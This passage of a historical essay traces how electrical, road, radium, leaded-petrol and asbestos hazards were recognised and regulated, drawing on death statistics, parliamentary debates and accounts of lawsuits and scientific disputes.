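| 1888 | 42 to 80 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| 1970 | 1,140 | 5.6 |
| 1980 | 1,100 | 4.8 |
| 1990 | 670 | 2.7 |
| Recent years | 250 to 300 | a little under 1 |

The present death rate is about the same as in 1888, but far more people are now exposed to electricity. Very few Americans had it at home in 1888. About two thirds of homes had it by 1930 and nearly all by 1970. Deaths per person rose as electricity spread, then fell by more than four fifths after 1970, when almost everyone was already exposed.

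The totals cannot show how much each control contributed to this fall. The American code began to require residual-current devices around 1970, first near swimming pools and then gradually in other places. Double-insulated tools and earthed sockets also became more common. But in the same period, ambulance crews began to carry defibrillators, and fewer people put up television aerials, which could touch overhead lines. The table also leaves out deaths in electrical fires, the hazard that originally worried insurers.

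Progress in preventing workplace deaths from electricity has slowed, with little change between 2011 and 2024, according to ESFI (2026), an American electrical-safety foundation. Contact with overhead power lines caused 49% of these deaths, and 70% of the victims had non-electrical jobs. Safety devices inside a house don't protect a roofer whose ladder touches a power line, and he has probably never had a lineman's training.

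### Why people could learn from electrical accidents

Electricity usually killed within minutes, so it didn't take decades to find out that a wire was dangerous. A fault normally burned one building or killed one or two people, and the company could switch off the circuit and repair it. Investigators could often find the cause in a melted wire or a gap in the insulation, but nobody established whose line had killed Feeks. Doctors were also slow to identify fibrillation, partly because it leaves no visible damage in the heart.

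Insurers were well placed to compare accidents because a company that insured dozens of mills could see many electrical fires in a year, while a mill owner might see one in his life. The company lost money on each fire, and it could use what it learned to require a better switch or thicker wire in every mill it covered, including those that had never had a fire.

Even with these advantages, the work was slow. The National Electrical Code came sixteen years after the New York rules. Brown asked in 1888 for a device that would cut off the current when an arc-light wire touched the earth, but American homes only began to get automatic protection against such leaks about eighty years later.

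## Cars and the acceptance of road deaths, 1865 to the present

Cars killed people as visibly as electric wires did, and far more often. The fire-protection engineer Wittasek (2026), in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*, puts US road deaths at about 4 million since 1899, including 39,254 in 2024. For most of the twentieth century, governments knew roughly how many people would die on the roads the following year, and most voters accepted those deaths.

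### The red flag law

In 1865, Parliament limited "locomotives" on British roads to 4 mph in the country and 2 mph in towns. These were steam traction engines, which could weigh 14 tons and travelled between farms to plough fields and haul wagons. Each needed a crew of three, one of whom walked at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag to warn riders and help with frightened horses. Petrol cars did not yet exist, but people often describe the law as one against cars. The investor Marc Andreessen has compared it to resistance to AI, according to the academic blog Crooked Timber.

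Parliament dropped the red flag requirement in 1878, several years before Karl Benz built his first petrol car, but someone still had to walk 20 yards ahead of the vehicle. Ministers were still misdescribing the law in 1896. According to Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates, Henry Chaplin told the Commons that June that existing law required the man in front to wave a red flag. In April, Lord Harris had told the Lords that the man carried the flag 40 yards ahead, a distance that appears in neither the 1865 Act nor the 1878 Act. BBC's *How the UK's first fatal car accident unfolded* (2010) says the flag requirement ended in 1865, but that is the year it began.

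The popular story is still partly right. The law defined a locomotive as almost anything that moved by mechanical power, and Harris said the courts had applied this definition to a motor tricycle. A motorist therefore needed two companions, one of them on foot, and could go no faster than a brisk walk. These rules were reasonable for a traction engine meeting a horse in a narrow lane, but they made a light car nearly useless.

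According to Hansard, Harris admitted that the government had drafted its bill "in the dark" because Britain had no experience of such vehicles. Chaplin spoke mostly about trade, complaining that foreigners held the chief patents. His critics worried about damage to roads and the future of horse breeding. The bill at first had no fixed speed limit because the law already banned "furious driving". One MP pointed out that policemen judged this partly by how hard the horse was working, which they could not do with a car. Hansard records that he proposed 14 mph, others wanted 10, and another suggested a limit halfway between the two. The Commons kept 14 but let officials set a lower limit.

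The UK's Locomotives on Highways Act 1896 received royal assent on 14 August. Three days later, before the Act came into force, a car on a demonstration ride at the Crystal Palace in London killed Bridget Driscoll, a 44-year-old labourer's wife. The driver, Arthur Edsall, had been driving for three weeks, and nobody had told him which side of the road to drive on. He said he was doing 4 mph, but a witness said he was going as fast as a good horse could gallop. The jury returned a verdict of accidental death, and the coroner hoped it would be the last death of its kind.

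### Britain abolishes its speed limits

Parliament raised the speed limit to 20 mph in 1903. A government speaker in Hansard's *Motor Cars Bill* told MPs that they all wanted to end the abuses of the motor car and differed only over the method. Drivers largely ignored the new limit, and motoring organisations became good at disputing the evidence in court. The Labour government abolished speed limits for cars from January 1931.

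Britain's transport minister, Herbert Morrison, boasted of having driven some 500,000 miles without an accident, according to *Traffic Accidents and Road Safety*, a chapter in a history of the country's roads. Like Senator Benton, who defended steamboats by citing his own safe journeys, Morrison was generalising from an unusually lucky case. His record could not show what careless drivers would do once they could choose their own speed.

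In *The 30mph speed limit sign*, Marsden blames the abolition of the speed limit for a huge rise in deaths, but the yearly figures make this doubtful. More than 7,000 people died on British roads in 1930, when the limit still applied, and about 6,700 in each of the next two years. Deaths then rose to 7,202 in 1933 and 7,343 in 1934. Since drivers had mostly ignored the limit, abolishing it may have changed less than either side expected. Between 1932 and 1934, according to official figures in Hansard (1935), deaths rose by nearly 50% among cyclists but only about 4% among pedestrians and 2% among people in or on motor vehicles.

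Crooked Timber estimates that about 70% of the 7,343 people killed on the roads in 1934 were pedestrians or cyclists, which is more plausible than Marsden's claim that all of them were pedestrians. Only about a tenth of households owned a car, so most of the victims probably came from families that had never had one.

### The 30 mph limit

In July 1934, Parliament passed a Road Traffic Act that set a 30 mph limit in built-up areas and required new drivers to take a test. John Moore-Brabazon, a Conservative MP, asked why people were so concerned about 7,000 road deaths when more than 6,000 people killed themselves each year without anyone making a fuss. The number of suicides was a reason to do more to prevent them, but it didn't justify doing less about cars. He still agreed to try the limit until the end of 1939, when Parliament could review the results, according to Commercial Motor's *Road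 Transport Activities*.

The limit began on 18 March 1935. Leslie Hore-Belisha, the transport minister, who had called the deaths "mass murder", told MPs that casualties in the first two weeks were 21.5% lower in city and town police districts and 16% lower in county districts than in the same weeks of 1934 (Hansard, 1935). By May, the areas where the limit generally applied accounted for more than 75% of the reduction in deaths (Hansard, 1935). Most people lived in these areas, so part of that concentration was to be expected. An MP asked whether the improvement came from the limit or from other experiments, which was a fair question because Hore-Belisha was introducing pedestrian crossings and driving tests at about the same time.

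Over the whole year, deaths fell by 822 from the 1934 total, or about 11%, although the number of vehicles grew. Hore-Belisha noted that deaths had fallen by twice the percentage that injuries had, and in British Official Wireless (1936) he presented this as conclusive proof that controlling speed was wise. Slower traffic should reduce deaths more than injuries, so the figures were consistent with his claim but did not prove it. The energy of a moving car is proportional to the square of its speed, so a car has about 1.8 times as much energy at 40 mph as at 30. Slower drivers have fewer collisions, and the people they hit are more likely to survive.

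Deaths rose again during the wartime blackout and reached a peacetime peak of nearly 8,000 in 1966, when Britain had far more cars. TRL (2026), a British transport research organisation, reports 1,538 deaths in Great Britain in 2025. Crooked Timber estimates that deaths per kilometre driven have fallen by around 99% since the 1930s, and credits roundabouts, safer cars, better training and medical care as well as speed limits. But *UK road safety*, by the charity Brake, finds no significant reduction in deaths and injuries over the last decade, apart from during the pandemic.

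### Who was to blame in American streets

In September 1899, an electric taxi in New York hit Henry Bliss, who died the next day. Smithsonian Magazine's *On This Day in 1899, a Car Fatally Struck a Pedestrian* identifies him as the first American known to have died after being hit by a car. By the early 1920s, cars were killing more than 10,000 Americans a year, many of them children on city streets.

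The historian Peter Norton describes the public reaction in *Fighting Traffic* (2008). Many people regarded the street as a place for walking and playing, and the motorist as an intruder who should be held responsible for the harm he did. Cities put up monuments to dead children and held memorial parades. In Cincinnati in 1923, more than 42,000 people signed a petition to fit every car with a governor that would limit its speed to 25 mph. Car dealers and motor clubs campaigned against the proposal, and the voters rejected it.

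The car industry organised to change how people explained accidents. A manufacturers' association supplied newspapers with accident reports that often blamed the pedestrian. Motor clubs popularised the word "jaywalker", from "jay", an insult for an ignorant country person. In 1925, Los Angeles adopted rules that largely confined pedestrians to crossings, and many other cities copied them.

The new rules changed who had to give way, although pedestrians did sometimes step out carelessly and crossings could protect them. A child who ran into the street in 1930 was breaking a rule by doing something that had been ordinary in 1910. Safety campaigns then focused on careless drivers and pedestrians. Few people blamed the car's designer, just as few had blamed the designers of boilers.

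### How people survive a crash

Hugh De Haven asked why some people survived violent impacts. He had been a cadet pilot in 1917 when his plane collided with another, and he came to believe that his seat belt's buckle had caused his internal injuries. In a 1942 paper, he investigated people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. He recorded how far they fell, what they landed on and how deeply they dented it, then calculated the force:

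average deceleration = speed² ÷ (2 × stopping distance)

A person travelling at 30 mph who stops within 5 centimetres against a steel dashboard undergoes an average deceleration of about 180 times the acceleration of gravity (180 g). If a belt and a crumpling car stop the same person over 60 centimetres, the average is about 15 g. De Haven concluded that people could briefly withstand around 200 g if the force was spread across the body and acted in a favourable direction. Because he had studied only survivors, he could not say how likely survival was, but even one survivor showed that such an impact was not always fatal.

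De Haven later led crash research at Cornell University, where his group collected standard reports on car crashes from police and doctors. The group found that people thrown out of a car were about five times as likely to die as those who stayed inside. Many drivers had believed it was better to be "thrown clear". Some of the difference may be because violent crashes throw more people out, but the result gave manufacturers a good reason to fit stronger door latches and belts.

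Many experts thought that a deceleration of about 18 g would be fatal. John Stapp, an Air Force doctor, tested this on himself by riding a rocket-powered sled that ran along rails and stopped abruptly, increasing the force over a series of rides. In December 1954, he reached 632 mph and stopped in 1.4 seconds, with an average deceleration of about 20 g and a peak of more than 40. He was temporarily blinded but recovered. His ride showed that a crash itself need not kill if the seat and harness held, but he was a fit adult in an elaborate harness, so it did not show what a child or an unbelted driver could survive. Stapp had noticed that the Air Force was losing more men in cars than in planes, and in 1955 he began an annual conference on car crashes.

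### Nader and the 1966 Act

American manufacturers were slow to use this research. Ford offered seat belts and padded dashboards as options on its 1956 models, but Chevrolet outsold it that year, and many people in the industry concluded that safety did not sell. The sales figures were weak evidence for this, since buyers also considered styling, engines and price.

In November 1965, Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*. He argued that manufacturers knew how to protect occupants in the "second collision", when they hit the inside of the car, but spent their money on styling and blamed drivers. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president apologised at a Senate hearing in March 1966. The scandal brought the book far more attention than it might otherwise have received.

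Nader's most famous example was the Chevrolet Corvair. He argued that its rear suspension could make drivers lose control, but federal tests published in 1972 found that it handled no worse than comparable cars. His broader argument did not depend on the Corvair, because a rigid steering column could crush a driver's chest whatever caused the crash.

In September 1966, President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which authorised the federal government to set safety standards for new cars. The first standards covered 1968 models and required seat belts and steering columns that collapsed on impact, among other protections. But most people did not wear their belts, and no American state required adults to wear them until New York did in 1984. The Australian state of Victoria had passed such a law in 1970, which Crooked Timber says reduced deaths there by 13%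 in one year.

The table uses approximate federal figures, except for the 2024 deaths, which come from Wittasek. The rates include deaths of pedestrians and cyclists as well as people in vehicles.

| Year | American road deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,000 | 24 |
| 1937 | 38,000 | 14 |
| 1950 | 33,000 | 7.2 |
| 1966 | 51,000 | 5.5 |
| 1980 | 51,000 | 3.3 |
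| 2000 | 42,000 | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.2 |

As with steamboats, the risk per mile was falling long before effective federal regulation. More than three quarters of the fall since 1921 had happened by 1966, as roads, brakes and tyres improved and drivers became more experienced. But the decline had slowed to about 1.7% a year between 1950 and 1966. It then sped up to about 3.6% a year until 1980.

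The Act was only one reason for the change. Congress also set a national speed limit of 55 mph in 1974, and emergency medicine improved. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers responded to safer cars by taking more risks, so that more pedestrians died and the standards saved few lives overall. Some drivers probably do this, but later studies generally found that the protection outweighed the added risk. In 2015, Charles Kahane of the federal road-safety agency estimated that vehicle safety equipment had saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. The total is uncertain because he had to estimate how many people would have died without the equipment, and it includes improvements that manufacturers made voluntarily.

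### Calabresi's gift

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi used to give first-year law students a thought experiment. As Wittasek retells it, a malevolent god offers society a gift that would make life more pleasant, in exchange for the lives of a thousand young people a year, chosen at random. Nearly all the students refused. Calabresi then asked how the gift differed from the car, which killed many times that number.

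The students could have answered him that cars save some lives, for instance by getting patients to hospital, whereas the god offers only a pleasanter life. They could also have said that drivers have some control over their own risk. But neither answer applies well to pedestrians, who may have little control over the cars that hit them. Wittasek counts 7,080 American pedestrians killed in 2024.

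The god's bargain also fixes the number of deaths, so the students could only accept or refuse. A society can keep its cars and reduce the deaths. Calabresi's work on accident law was largely about this choice. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that the law should aim to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to make whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply bear its cost. A manufacturer, for example, can redesign a steering column once for a million cars instead of relying on every driver to avoid every crash.

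### Was the bargain worth it?

Accepting a large number of deaths could be rational. Cars took people to better jobs, doctors to their patients and farmers to market, and most people who could afford one bought one despite knowing the danger. At the 1966 rate, a car driven 10,000 miles in a year had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being involved in a death, counting each death once. Many owners would have accepted this risk to have the use of a car. Giving up cars would still have left deaths from horses, which killed about 200 people in New York in 1900. No one in 1920 could have built a car as safe as a modern one, because engineers still had to learn how bodies and vehicles behave in a crash. They learned much of it from people who had been hurt.

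The benefits of cars are good reasons for having them, but they don't justify every death that came with them. Britain's 1935 speed limit used no new science, and the country could have enforced a similar one years earlier. In the United States, De Haven published his findings in 1942, but federal standards first applied to the 1968 models. More than 900,000 Americans died on the roads in between. If better design had prevented only a tenth of these deaths, an earlier start would have saved about 90,000 people. It might have saved fewer, since old cars stay on the road for years and many people would not have fastened their belts.

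A comparison between countries also suggests that many road deaths remain avoidable. TRL gives a British rate of four deaths per billion vehicle miles in 2025, or 0.4 per 100 million, a third of the American rate in 2024. At the British rate, about 13,000 Americans would have died in 2024 instead of 39,254. The United States could not close the whole gap by copying British rules, because more of its driving is on fast rural roads. But cars are also widely used in Britain, so its lower rate makes it difficult to argue that the other 26,000 deaths were an unavoidable result of having cars.

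## Radium, leaded petrol and asbestos: harm that took years to appear

In 1922, an assistant surgeon general at the US Public Health Service proposed testing whether lead in petrol would poison the public. The director of the division that would have done the work opposed the proposal. He argued that a study might take a year and would have little practical use, because trying the fuel under ordinary conditions would show whether it was dangerous (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985, *A 'Gift of God'?*).

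The director was relying on trial and error, which means making a technology safe by using it and correcting the causes of its failures. This had worked tolerably well for boilers and wiring, which hurt people at once, but it works badly when harm takes years to appear. People who feel well keep using a product and recommend it to others, so exposure spreads before anyone falls ill. By the time the first users become ill, they may have changed jobs and been exposed to many other substances, and a doctor who sees one patient has little reason to suspect a factory the patient left years ago. Comparing hundreds of workers could still reveal the cause, but their employer often holds the records.

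### X-rays and radium

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and people who worked with them reported burns the next year. Elihu Thomson, the engineer who had withheld AC from homes until he had a safer transformer, tested the rays by holding a finger close to an X-ray tube. He noticed little for several days, but then the finger reddened, swelled and blistered.

Clarence Dally, a glassblower who worked for Edison, often tested X-ray tubes by putting his own hand in the beam. He felt nothing, so he had no reason to pull it away. His skin ulcerated and he developed cancer. Surgeons amputated parts of both arms, but he died in October 1904, aged 39, and Edison gave up working on X-rays.

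Radium emits radiation without a machine, and physicists who carried it in their pockets soon found that it burned them too. By 1920, people who handled large amounts generally knew its dangers. *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* (Coursey, 2022) describes how Noah Dorsey, who ran the radium section of the US Bureau of Standards, burned his hands and introduced forceps and shields for his staff. In January 1922, the Public Health Service began an 18-month study of the section's workers. Investigators tested their blood and placed dental X-ray film on their bodies. The film showed that their foreheads were receiving a large dose, and the investigators immediately introduced measures to reduce it.

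During the First World War, the company that became the US Radium Corporation employed up to 250 women in Orange, New Jersey, some as young as 15, to paint watches and instrument dials. The paint contained radium and zinc sulphide, which made it glow in the dark. The company encouraged the women to shape the brush between their lips to give it a finer point, and they swallowed a little paint each time. A worker could paint 400 to 500 small watch dials a day, according to a 1928 interview quoted in *Archival records housed at USTUR support radium dial worker dosimetry*.

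The paint contained about a milligram of radium for every 30 to 40 grams of zinc sulphide. Just 3.5 milligrams of paint held 0.1 micrograms (millionths of a gram) of radium, the limit experts later set for a worker's whole body. Most swallowed radium passes out of the body, but radium is chemically similar to calcium, so the body builds some of the rest into bone. Its most damaging radiation is alpha particles, which travel less than a tenth of a millimetre in flesh. The dead outer layer of the skin stops alpha particles that come from outside the body, but radium in bone emits them close to living cells and marrow. This exposure lasts for the rest of a person's life, because radium takes 1,600 years to decay by half.

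The company had some excuse for not expecting this. Doctors gave patients radium to drink, and the American Medical Association approved of such treatments from 1914 until 1932. Herman Schlundt, a chemist who advised the company, had swallowed radium to see how quickly it would leave his body. The amounts also looked tiny compared with the grams that Dorsey had handled. In 1917, a manager could honestly have believed that the paint was safe, although he had done nothing to find out. Nobody measured how much radium was in the painters' bodies, although laboratories measured radium for sale to within about 5%, because it cost $100,000 a gram.

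### The evidence in the bones

Grace Fryer painted dials from 1917 to 1920 and then took another job. In 1924 she consulted a dentist, Theodor Blum, who found her jaw wasting away and suspected the paint. Blum published the first report of what he called "radium jaw" that year, according to *Malignancy from Radium* (Loutit, 1970). Another painter, Mollie Maggia, had died in 1922, but her death certificate listed syphilis as the cause.

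The company asked Cecil Drinker, a Harvard specialist in industrial disease, to investigate. He and his colleagues, including his wife Katherine, concluded in June 1924 that radium was the likely cause. The company's president, Arthur Roeder, disputed the report and would not let them publish it. He also gave New Jersey's labour department a misleading account that described the workers as healthy. The Drinkers published their findings in 1925 after learning what he had done. Roeder's conduct is much harder to excuse than the company's early ignorance, because experts he had chosen had told him the likely cause.

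Harrison Martland, the county medical examiner, tested the patients directly with an electroscope, in which a thin charged leaf stands away from its support. Radiation makes the surrounding air conduct electricity, so the charge leaks away and the leaf falls at a speed that shows how much radiation is present. In June 1925, Martland placed an electroscope 18 inches above the chest of Sarah Maillefer, a dying dial painter. He also tested her breath, because radium decays into radon, a radioactive gas that people exhale. When she died two days later, he burned samples of her bones to ash and measured the radium in them. Finding radium in both living and dead patients made it very difficult to blame some other disease.

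Fryer and four other women sued in 1927. New Jersey law normally gave injured workers two years to sue, and Fryer's deadline had passed before she knew what was wrong with her. In April 1928, three days before a court hearing in the case, the company's experts held an electroscope near each woman and reported no radium. Elizabeth Hughes, a physicist working for the women's lawyer, had tested their breath and seen the electroscope's leaf fall at least twice as fast as normal, a sign of radioactivity. Coursey recounts that the company's lawyer made her admit she was a housewife with small children and pressed her to say how tiny a quantity she had detected. A tiny quantity in the breath did not show that the quantity in the bones was safe, though the question was scientifically reasonable. That November, another expert measured the women alongside the company's scientists and pronounced all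 five radioactive.

The company had already settled the case in June 1928, paying each woman $10,000, a pension of $600 a year and her medical costs, without admitting liability. Newspapers had accused it of trying to delay the trial until the women were dead.

Dial painters mostly stopped pointing brushes with their lips after 1926, which removed the worst exposure at almost no cost, but some exposure remained. A Public Health Service survey in 1929–30 found as much as 11.3 micrograms of radium in people who had started before 1927 and as much as 3.5 in those who had started later. The body of Mollie Maggia, a dial painter, had contained 48.4 micrograms when it was exhumed in 1927. The first official limit, 0.1 micrograms, came in 1941. Surveyors in 1930 couldn't have enforced it, since their measurements from outside the body had a probable error of 0.3 micrograms. By 1941, the physicist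 Robley Evans had worked out how to calculate the radium in a person's body from the radon in their breath. The nine men on the committee that set the limit chose a level at which they would be comfortable if the worker were their own wife or daughter, though they left this test out of the published handbook.

### Lead in petrol

An engine "knocks" when its fuel ignites too early, which wastes power and damages the engine. In December 1921, Thomas Midgley of General Motors found that traces of tetraethyl lead prevented this. Sutton, in *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel*, notes that people had long known lead to be toxic. But less than a teaspoon of the compound treated a gallon of petrol, and it let car makers build more efficient engines at a time when many experts feared that America would run out of oil. These were good reasons to want an anti-knock additive, but weaker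 reasons to choose lead, because alcohol also prevented knock, though a gallon of fuel needed much more of it. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline*, writes that industry executives falsely claimed to have no alternative.

In October 1922, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service that making the additive had already caused several serious poisonings. He also thought lead dust would collect near the ground on busy roads. The Surgeon General asked DuPont, which was to manufacture the additive, about the danger. Midgley answered, conceding that nobody had done any experiments but predicting that the average street would have too little lead to detect. Sales of the fuel began in February 1923.

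General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust. Rosner and Markowitz trace how the company gained control of the results. The first contract, in September 1923, left the bureau fairly free to publish its conclusions. In June 1924, General Motors obtained the right to comment on any manuscript before publication. Two months later its new subsidiary, the Ethyl Corporation, asked for the right to approve manuscripts, and the bureau agreed. Officials avoided the word "lead" in letters to one another because newspapers might find out. Readers could no longer tell whether the bureau would have published unfavourable measurements, although this does not prove that its measurements were wrong.

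In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey died, and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. The company's doctor suggested that "nothing ought to be said about this matter in the public interest". Midgley blamed the workers for ignoring warnings, although the county prosecutor thought many had never known the danger. To reassure reporters, Midgley rubbed the additive on his own hands. He had taken time off the previous year to recover from lead poisoning. At a DuPont plant, the *New York Times* counted more than 300 poisonings in two years. Workers there called the building "the House of the Butterflies" because so many of them hallucinated insects.

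New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that exhaust from the fuel posed no danger to the public.

The deaths came from large doses of the concentrated additive, which reaches the brain within days. They were a very poor guide to the danger for drivers and pedestrians, because exhaust put small amounts of ordinary lead compounds into the air. Ethyl's supporters were right about this difference but wrong to infer that the small amounts were harmless. In an April 1925 speech that appears in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the government noticed.

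### The Kehoe rule

Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925, and later that month the Surgeon General held a conference of companies, doctors and trade unions. Robert Kehoe, a physician who advised Ethyl, promised that if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, distribution of leaded petrol "will be discontinued from that moment". Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a useful material "on the basis of opinion". *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) argues that this principle, often called the Kehoe rule, delayed controls for about four decades.

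Part of Kehoe's argument was sound. The critics had little evidence about exhaust, and a government that banned every product someone feared would ban many useful ones. A hospital director at the conference proposed the opposite rule, that the fuel should stay off sale until somebody conclusively showed it was not poisonous. Nobody could have met that standard either. But Kehoe's rule favored the company regardless of the evidence, because Ethyl could keep earning money from the fuel while critics looked for proof and the public bore the risk, and nobody could enforce the promise.

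The conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint a committee, which had only about seven months to report. It compared 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers who used leaded fuel, others who did not, and factory workers who handled lead. Leaded petrol had been on sale for less than three years, so no driver in the study could have been exposed to it for longer. In January 1926, the committee found "no good grounds" at present for prohibiting leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use.

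The committee had found slight storage of lead in some of the men, and it warned that longer experience might reveal poisoning or less obvious chronic disease. It said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". The Public Health Service declined to pay for further work and, on Kehoe's advice, left it to the industry.

Kehoe did most of the research. The lead industry built his laboratory in Cincinnati, paid nearly all of his salary and financed most of his work. He later said that the laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of exposure to lead. He helped make the additive factories safer. But the arrangement could favour his sponsors without his falsifying anything, because when scientists at one laboratory choose nearly all the questions, others may never investigate the ones they prefer to avoid.

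His main conclusion was that lead was natural in the human body and harmless below a threshold, which he put at about 80 micrograms per decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood. His evidence included lead he had found in people in a Mexican village with few cars. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery, which made them a poor comparison group, and by the middle of the century it was hard to find a better one. Kovarik estimates that 90% of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976.

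### Patterson and Needleman

In the 1950s, Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, calculated the age of the Earth from traces of lead in meteorites. To do this, he had to keep his samples free of the lead in his laboratory's air, water and glassware. The work made him unusually good at measuring very small amounts of lead, and he noticed how much of it came from human activity.

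In September 1965, Patterson argued that scientists had mistaken typical lead levels for natural ones. He used the amounts in rocks, soils and water to estimate how much lead would reach people without industry. He put the natural level in blood at about 0.2 micrograms per decilitre, compared with about 20 in the average American. He had no preindustrial blood to test, so this was an inference, and it did not by itself show that 20 micrograms made anyone ill. But it undermined the assumption that a level common to everyone must be safe.

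The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman looked for harm from lead in children who had no symptoms. A blood test mainly shows recent exposure, so he collected milk teeth, which store lead for years. In his 1979 study, he and his colleagues asked for teeth from 3,329 young schoolchildren in two towns near Boston and received them from 2,335. After excluding children with other possible problems, they chose 58 with high lead and 100 with low lead for detailed testing.

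The average IQ was about 102 in the high-lead group and about 107 in the low-lead group. Teachers who did not know the lead results also rated 2,146 children and reported more distraction and disorganisation in children with higher lead levels. A parent or doctor would not notice a loss of four or five IQ points in one child, but if a population's average falls from 100 to 95.5 and the standard deviation stays at 15, the share of children below 70 roughly doubles, from 2.3% to 4.5%.

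Families with more lead in their homes were also often poorer, and poverty affects test scores. Needleman adjusted for parents' education, IQ and other factors, but the psychologist Claire Ernhart argued that he had not adjusted for enough of them. In 1983, an expert panel for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that the study neither proved nor disproved his conclusion. He reanalysed the data, and the agency accepted the result. In 1991, Ernhart and the psychologist Sandra Scarr accused him of misconduct. Both had been expert witnesses for the defence in a lead-pollution case. A university hearing cleared him the next year, though it criticised some of his methods. The critics' work for the defence did not make their questions unreasonable, and the best answer to them was that other researchers found similar effects in other children. In 1990, in *What can the study of lead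 teach us about other toxicants?*, Needleman reported effects at 15 micrograms per decilitre, less than a fifth of Kehoe's threshold.

The EPA had proposed limits on lead in petrol in February 1972, seven years before Needleman's study. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, the official who wrote the proposal struggled to find scientists willing to support it publicly. The agency abandoned Kehoe's rule by interpreting the Clean Air Act as allowing regulation without irrefutable evidence of harm. It issued the limits in December 1973, and a federal appeal court upheld them in 1976.

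Health was only one reason for the change. From 1975, most new American cars had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust. Lead ruins these converters, so car makers that had once wanted leaded petrol now needed unleaded. Between 1976 and 1980, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37%, closely following the fall in leaded petrol use. This was strong evidence that lead from exhaust had been reaching people, contrary to what Midgley had predicted in 1922. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. Many small piston-engined planes still use leaded fuel.

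### Asbestos and the workers who were left

Asbestos is a mineral that splits into fine fibres and does not burn. Theatre fires killed 2,216 people in the 1870s and 1880s, and an author in 1919 claimed that asbestos could have saved 95% of them. That figure is surely too high, but the makers of asbestos had a strong argument that it protected people from fire. It also insulated boilers and improved brakes.

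When the inspector Lucy Deane reported on asbestos in 1898, she already knew of workers with injured lungs, and a medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found particles as sharp as glass. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's first volume, note that Deane anticipated a common excuse, that healthy old workers show a trade is safe. She wrote that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive, because they have outlived their mates. In the 1980s, asbestos workers still pointed to the healthy pensioners at the annual party, a group that excluded those who had died.

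In 1899, Montague Murray, a London doctor, treated a 33-year-old man who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man told him he was the only one still alive of the ten people who were in his workroom when he started. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906 but added that factories now did much more to control dust, so the disease was less likely to occur. Nobody checked the nine deaths, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases.

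Murray's reasoning was plausible, and people repeated it for the rest of the century. Gee and Greenberg call the problem the "latency lacuna". Suppose that dust causes lung cancer after 25 years and a factory installs fans in 1931. The cancers that appear in 1950 come from the old dust, so the owner can reasonably say that they aren't evidence about present conditions. By 1956, when cancers from the dust of 1931 begin to appear, he has installed better fans and can make the same argument. He may be right, but nobody can know until it is too late for the people working there.

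By 1918, American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers because they thought the work was too dangerous. As with the early linemen, this saved the insurers money but did not make employers change anything.

In the first large British study, in 1930, the medical inspector Merewether and the factory inspector Price examined 363 workers for asbestosis, or scarring of the lungs, and found it in about a quarter of them. Nobody employed for less than four years had it, compared with 66% of those employed for 20 years or more. If they had examined only new workers, they would have concluded that asbestos was harmless. They probably underestimated how common the disease was, because they left out anyone who had already quit through illness.

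Parliament acted quickly by the standards of this history. Rules introduced in 1931 required dust control, medical checks and compensation, but they covered only parts of manufacturing, and inspectors brought only two prosecutions before 1969. The rules did not protect builders and insulation workers, who often breathed more dust. In 1946, an American study of shipyard pipe coverers concluded that the work was safe after finding only three cases of asbestosis in more than a thousand workers. About 95% of those workers had done the job for less than ten years. Merewether and Price had avoided this error of judging the danger mainly from workers with short exposure.

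### Asbestos and cancer

In 1953, the British firm Turner Brothers asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study deaths among its workers. He followed 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years in dusty areas and compared their deaths with those expected from rates in the male population. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* reports that 39 of the men had died, compared with an expected 15.4, and that 11 had died of lung cancer, compared with an expected 0.8. Doll put the added risk at about ten times the normal risk. With so few deaths, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 to 25 times, but chance could not plausibly explain the excess. Doll published his results in 1955, although the firm's directors tried to stop him.

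Companies could still reasonably argue that the men Doll studied had started work before the 1931 rules. Smoking also made the cause harder to establish. Later researchers found that asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by about 5, smoking alone by about 10, and the two together by more than 50. The asbestos and tobacco industries could therefore each blame the other's product, although removing either would have prevented most of the cancers among people exposed to both.

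Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, was much easier to trace to asbestos because it is otherwise very rare. In 1960, doctors in South Africa reported 47 cases and found earlier contact with asbestos in all but two. Some of the patients' only contact had been playing on asbestos waste dumps as children. A London study of 76 cases found that more than half of the patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did. Of the rest, a third had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory.

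A few months of exposure could cause the disease about 40 years later. Scientists who followed 17,800 North American insulation workers, described in *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers*, found that the death rate rose steeply with time:

yearly risk is roughly proportional to (years since first exposure)^3.5
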